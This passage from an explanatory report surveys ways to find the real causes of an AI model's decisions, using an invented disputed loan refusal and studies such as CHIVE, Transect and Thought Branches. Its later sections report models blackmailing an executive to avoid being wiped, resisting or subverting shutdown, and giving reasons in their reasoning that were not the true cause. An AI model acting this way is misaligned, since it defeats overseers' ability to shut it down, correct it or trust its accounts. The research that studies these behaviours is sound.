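| Read activations | The model's weights | Whether the model represented something it did not write down |

### Tracing each claim to a passage

Transect, a software package by Pilditch and colleagues, links every label and event in a report to the transcript turns it came from. Some parts extract recorded facts, such as token counts and messages from a human operator, without a model. Other parts use a model to sort the agent's activity into categories that the analyst defines in advance.

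Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on the run in which an agent had to write a research paper. Claude Opus 4.7 classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising". A reader can open both and see that the agent was planning to derive theoretical results for a method it had already proposed.

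The links can't show why there were only two. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the classifier may have missed some because it gave each output a single label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. They also caution that agreement among repeated labels shows only consistency, and that checking whether the labels are correct requires comparing them with something like human experts' labels.

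The links also can't explain why the agent spent its effort as it did. It used about 7.8 million tokens reviewing its own paper and about 22,000 thinking of solutions. The agent may have preferred tractable work, the surrounding software may have supported scientific work poorly, or the scientific reasoning may be missing from the transcript. Pilditch and colleagues say that Transect can't distinguish these explanations by itself, and suggest changing the set-up and running the task again.

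*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that connects an agent's conclusions to the evidence for them. A program first copies the messages, tool calls and results of a session. A model then groups these records into steps and phases, and draws links between them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

In one session, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. A reviewer could trace the daily pattern in its final report back to the plot, the script that produced the plot, a first run that failed because a software package was missing, and the repair. In another session, an agent added a function to a code library, tested it, noticed an unhandled case and tested again. Its final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

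The copied records are dependable, but Kim and colleagues warn that the groups and links the model adds can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They present these two cases without measuring accuracy. The links matter most for a question about reasons. A "supports" link from the applicant's fourteen months of employment to the refusal would look like evidence that short employment caused the refusal, but the model might have drawn it only because short employment is a familiar argument for refusing a loan. The link would then repeat the reconstruction's claim without testing it.

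Tracing claims to passages is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches wrong figures, misquotations and invented details. A lender could ask the second model to split its explanation into separate claims, cite a passage for each, and mark any claim that no passage establishes. In the loan file, the second model should mark the claim that short employment caused the refusal, because the only passage supporting it is the first model's own statement.

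### Comparing many stored decisions

A lender that has only records can learn more about causes by studying many of them together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 stored transcripts for refusals, faults in tool use and distinctive ways models fail. One failed tool call may look like an agent's mistake, but if the same call fails in hundreds of transcripts, the tool is a more likely cause.

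Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 decisions by the same version of its model. It refused 124 of the 200 applicants from the disputed postcode, or 62%, and 210 of the 800 applicants from elsewhere, or 26%. None of the files lists the postcode as a reason, and each refusal looks ordinary by itself, but the difference in rates could reveal that the postcode influenced the decisions.

It could also mislead, because people in this postcode may earn less. The table shows two lenders with the same totals but different results once applicants are divided by income.

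| Income | Where applicants live | Refusals at lender A | Refusals at lender B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 35,000 | This postcode | 120 of 160 (75%) | 104 of 160 (65%) |
| Below 35,000 | Elsewhere | 150 of 200 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 35,000 or more | This postcode | 4 of 40 (10%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| 35,000 or more | Elsewhere | 60 of 600 (10%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| All | This postcode | 124 of 200 (62%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
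| All | Elsewhere | 210 of 800 (26%) | 210 of 800 (26%) |

At lender A, the postcode makes no difference to the chance of refusal among people in the same income group. At lender B, living in this postcode roughly doubles the chance of refusal in both groups. A second model given only the totals might attribute refusals to the postcode at both lenders, which would be wrong for lender A.

Lender B's figures are not proof either, because applicants from this postcode may also ask for larger loans or have more debt. The lender can divide the files further, but it has only 40 higher-income applicants from the postcode, and dividing those by debt and time in the job would leave a handful in each group. Unlike someone studying a human loan officer, a lender that kept the text the model received has a record of every possible confounder, because the model could distinguish applications only by that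 text. The lender may still have too few cases to separate the confounders.

The stated reasons are worth comparing too. Suppose lender B's model wrote "short employment history" in 70 of the 124 refusals, but 30 of those 70 applicants had been in their jobs for more than five years. The phrase would then be a poor guide to what the model objected to, even in files where it accurately describes the applicant.

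Patterns over time have the same weakness. In the research-paper run, Pilditch and colleagues found that 18 of the 57 messages from the human operator came within three steps of the start of a new phase of work. Those messages may have redirected the agent, or the operator may have been responding to a change already under way.

### Rerunning the first model with one change

If the first model is still available, the lender can decide for itself what differs between two applications. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the lender needs to run each version many times. Suppose it gets these results (also invented):

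| Version of the application | Refusals in 30 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 27 |
| Forty months in the job instead of fourteen | 25 |
| A different postcode | 6 |

A longer time in the job led to two fewer refusals, which could easily be chance, although 30 runs can't rule out a moderate effect. Changing the postcode cut refusals from 27 to 6, a drop far too large to be chance. A reconstruction that names short employment as the main cause therefore fails the test, and one that names the postcode passes.

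The lender should try several other postcodes in case the one it chose is unusually favourable. It should also try the new postcode together with the longer employment, because time in the job might matter elsewhere but make little difference in this postcode, where the model refuses almost everyone. If the lender's software added the nearest branch to the original text, the lender has to change that too, or the model could still infer the neighbourhood.

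CHIVE, which *Would this change your answer?* introduced in August 2026, automates such experiments for behaviour that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The first model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
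3. **Investigate.** The investigating model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments, collects new answers to each version, and proposes a cause. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

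The other experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Inputs named "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Inputs named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Inputs named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A request to look for bugs | 43% |
| A comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |

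The investigating model concluded that names suggesting the ends of a range misled Gemma, and the results for the renamed inputs support this well. However, the model also listed as refuted the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to be helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. The researchers expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and rely on the measured results instead.

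An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 for the investigating and judging models, excluding the cost of running the first model, which the researchers did on their own servers. Cheaper investigating models produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. For a lender with one disputed refusal, access to the first model is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

CHIVE also found causes that a model misreported in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigating model moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A second model reading the original transcript would have found a sensible reason and missed the effect of the show's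 position, much as the stocking shoppers did.

To measure how much a reader can infer without a rerun, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from Gemma and described one edit to the prompt. Opus had to judge whether the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It correctly judged 73% of the edits that did and 74% of those that did not, where guessing would give 50%.

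The researchers also measured AUROC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not. Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.79 and 0.82. On a version of Qwen3-8B that wrote out its reasoning, the score from the transcript alone was 0.87, perhaps because the reasoning helped.

On these results, a second model is accurate enough to be useful for choosing what to test. But it was still wrong about one edit in four, even though it only had to assess a cause suggested to it. Excluding behaviours without a concrete cause made the test easier, but the edits that did not matter were harder to rule out because they were all ones the investigating model had chosen to try.

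The researchers found no sign of privileged access in the same data. When they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model being described. This held whichever model the examples described. The researchers are unsure why Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same pair of models. The effect may be fragile or may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns of behaviour, which takes more data when the prompts are so varied.

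### Resampling from inside the reasoning

Changing the input shows what the decision depends on, but not how the written reasoning contributed. To find that out, researchers can keep the chain of thought before a chosen sentence and have the model rewrite the rest many times. If the model usually reaches the same decision whether or not it writes that sentence, the sentence probably had little influence.

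In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the system that afternoon. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

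After a sentence is deleted, the model may make the same point later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat of exposure, had more effect.

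A second model reading one of these transcripts could easily have quoted the sentence about survival and given self-preservation as the motive. The experiment suggests that such sentences were closer to post-hoc rationalisations. Macar and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation played a part, since it could influence a model without appearing in the text.

The way researchers edit the reasoning also affects the result. When they inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the model's decisions barely changed. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point, expressing the same kinds of doubt, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who inserted only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't affect the decision.

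In another experiment, the researchers studied hints that had changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider, so a reviewer looking for one false sentence might not find any.

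Researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, giving it each résumé under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, but the name affected which arguments Qwen raised. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made it more likely to reject them. Across eight résumés, differences in the arguments accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men, though the result was statistically significant for only five.

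The postcode could affect the loan decision in the same way, by making the model more likely to bring up the applicant's fourteen months of employment. The short employment would then have played a real part in the refusal, but the model would not have dwelt on it for someone from another area. This would also fit the invented reruns, because a model given forty months instead could find another objection. A lender could look for this effect by resampling, but only if it has the raw reasoning and can make the model continue from partway through. This is possible with open-weight models. A summary of a hosted model's reasoning isn't enough.

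Changing the instructions is a simpler experiment that can also change the apparent motive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined a test by Palisade Research in which models resisted being shut down. In Google DeepMind's setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro works through maths problems until a message warns that its next request for a problem will shut it down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, and they ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

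| Version | Gemini complied |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions state that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is complete | 100% |

Gemini sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script. Its reasoning referred to finishing the maths task or saving its progress, and it stopped resisting when the instructions made the priority clear. Google DeepMind concludes that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, without ruling out a mild preference for self-preservation. Someone who read only the transcripts in which Gemini resisted might have concluded that it wanted to survive.

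One commenter on the post disagreed with this description, arguing that Gemini recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal but gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself. The experiment identified what changes the behaviour, but both accounts fit the percentages in the table, so people can still disagree about what to call the motive.

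The result may also depend on wording. Palisade's clarified instructions did not eliminate the resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. A later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. Their behaviour varied with how clear the instruction was and where it appeared, so an explanation based on one prompt may not hold for another.

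### Reading activations

Researchers with the model's weights can look for causes that it never wrote down. *Would this change your answer?* tested three kinds of tool for this:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a description in ordinary words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into separate features, which usually have short labels.

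The researchers repeated the test in which a second model predicts the effect of an edit, but this time they let the second model use one tool up to five times. The table gives the AUROC scores for predictions about Gemma.

| Second model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
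| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool uses did not help Opus either. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 edits that did matter, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3.

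The interpretability tools sometimes gave useful clues but could also mislead. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and supplied the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The descriptions of its activations pointed to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

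The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something and ask an auditor to find it. For example, an auditor can discover a model's secret word by looking for concepts that are active when the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. The CHIVE researchers think that such training adds content to the activations that seems out of place, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt.

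The loan refusal is probably more like the ordinary case. A model that reads an application will represent the postcode whether or not the postcode affects its decision, so finding the postcode in the activations would not show that it caused the refusal. A tool might be more useful if someone had secretly trained the model to refuse people from certain areas.

The test covered only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded methods that change activations and observe the result, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the second model was supposed to predict. Such methods might reveal causes that reading activations alone does not.

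### The original decision and the rerun

In the invented results, the model refused in 27 of 30 runs with the original postcode and in 6 of 30 with another. At most 6 of the 27 refusals would therefore have happened with the other postcode too, so at least 21, or 78%, depended on the postcode. That percentage is approximate because each version was run only 30 times. If the applicant's actual refusal was typical, the postcode probably decided it. But reruns show only what the model tends to do, so nobody can tell whether that refusal was one of the exceptions.

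Even a small edit can change several things at once. A different postcode may suggest different house prices or a longer journey to work, and forty months in the job may conflict with another date in the application. In CHIVE's data, a model that checked the edits found that about 10% had changed more than one factor. For roughly another 10%, a new edit that a model wrote from the same description did not have the same effect.

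Some behaviour has no cause that an edit can isolate. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a model that names a character Sarah in one story and Anna in another after trivial changes to the prompt. Similarly, if a loan application is close to the model's threshold, many small edits might each turn the refusal into an approval, and no single one would be the reason.

The exact model may also be gone, as it was for METR's investigators, or the provider may have updated it under the same name. The lender could check how often a successor reproduces the original model's stored decisions, then rerun the case on it. Close agreement would make the successor a better substitute, especially if the stored cases included people from the disputed postcode with long employment histories. But two models can agree on nearly every stored case and still differ on the edited application, and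 the lender can no longer get the original model's answer to that application.
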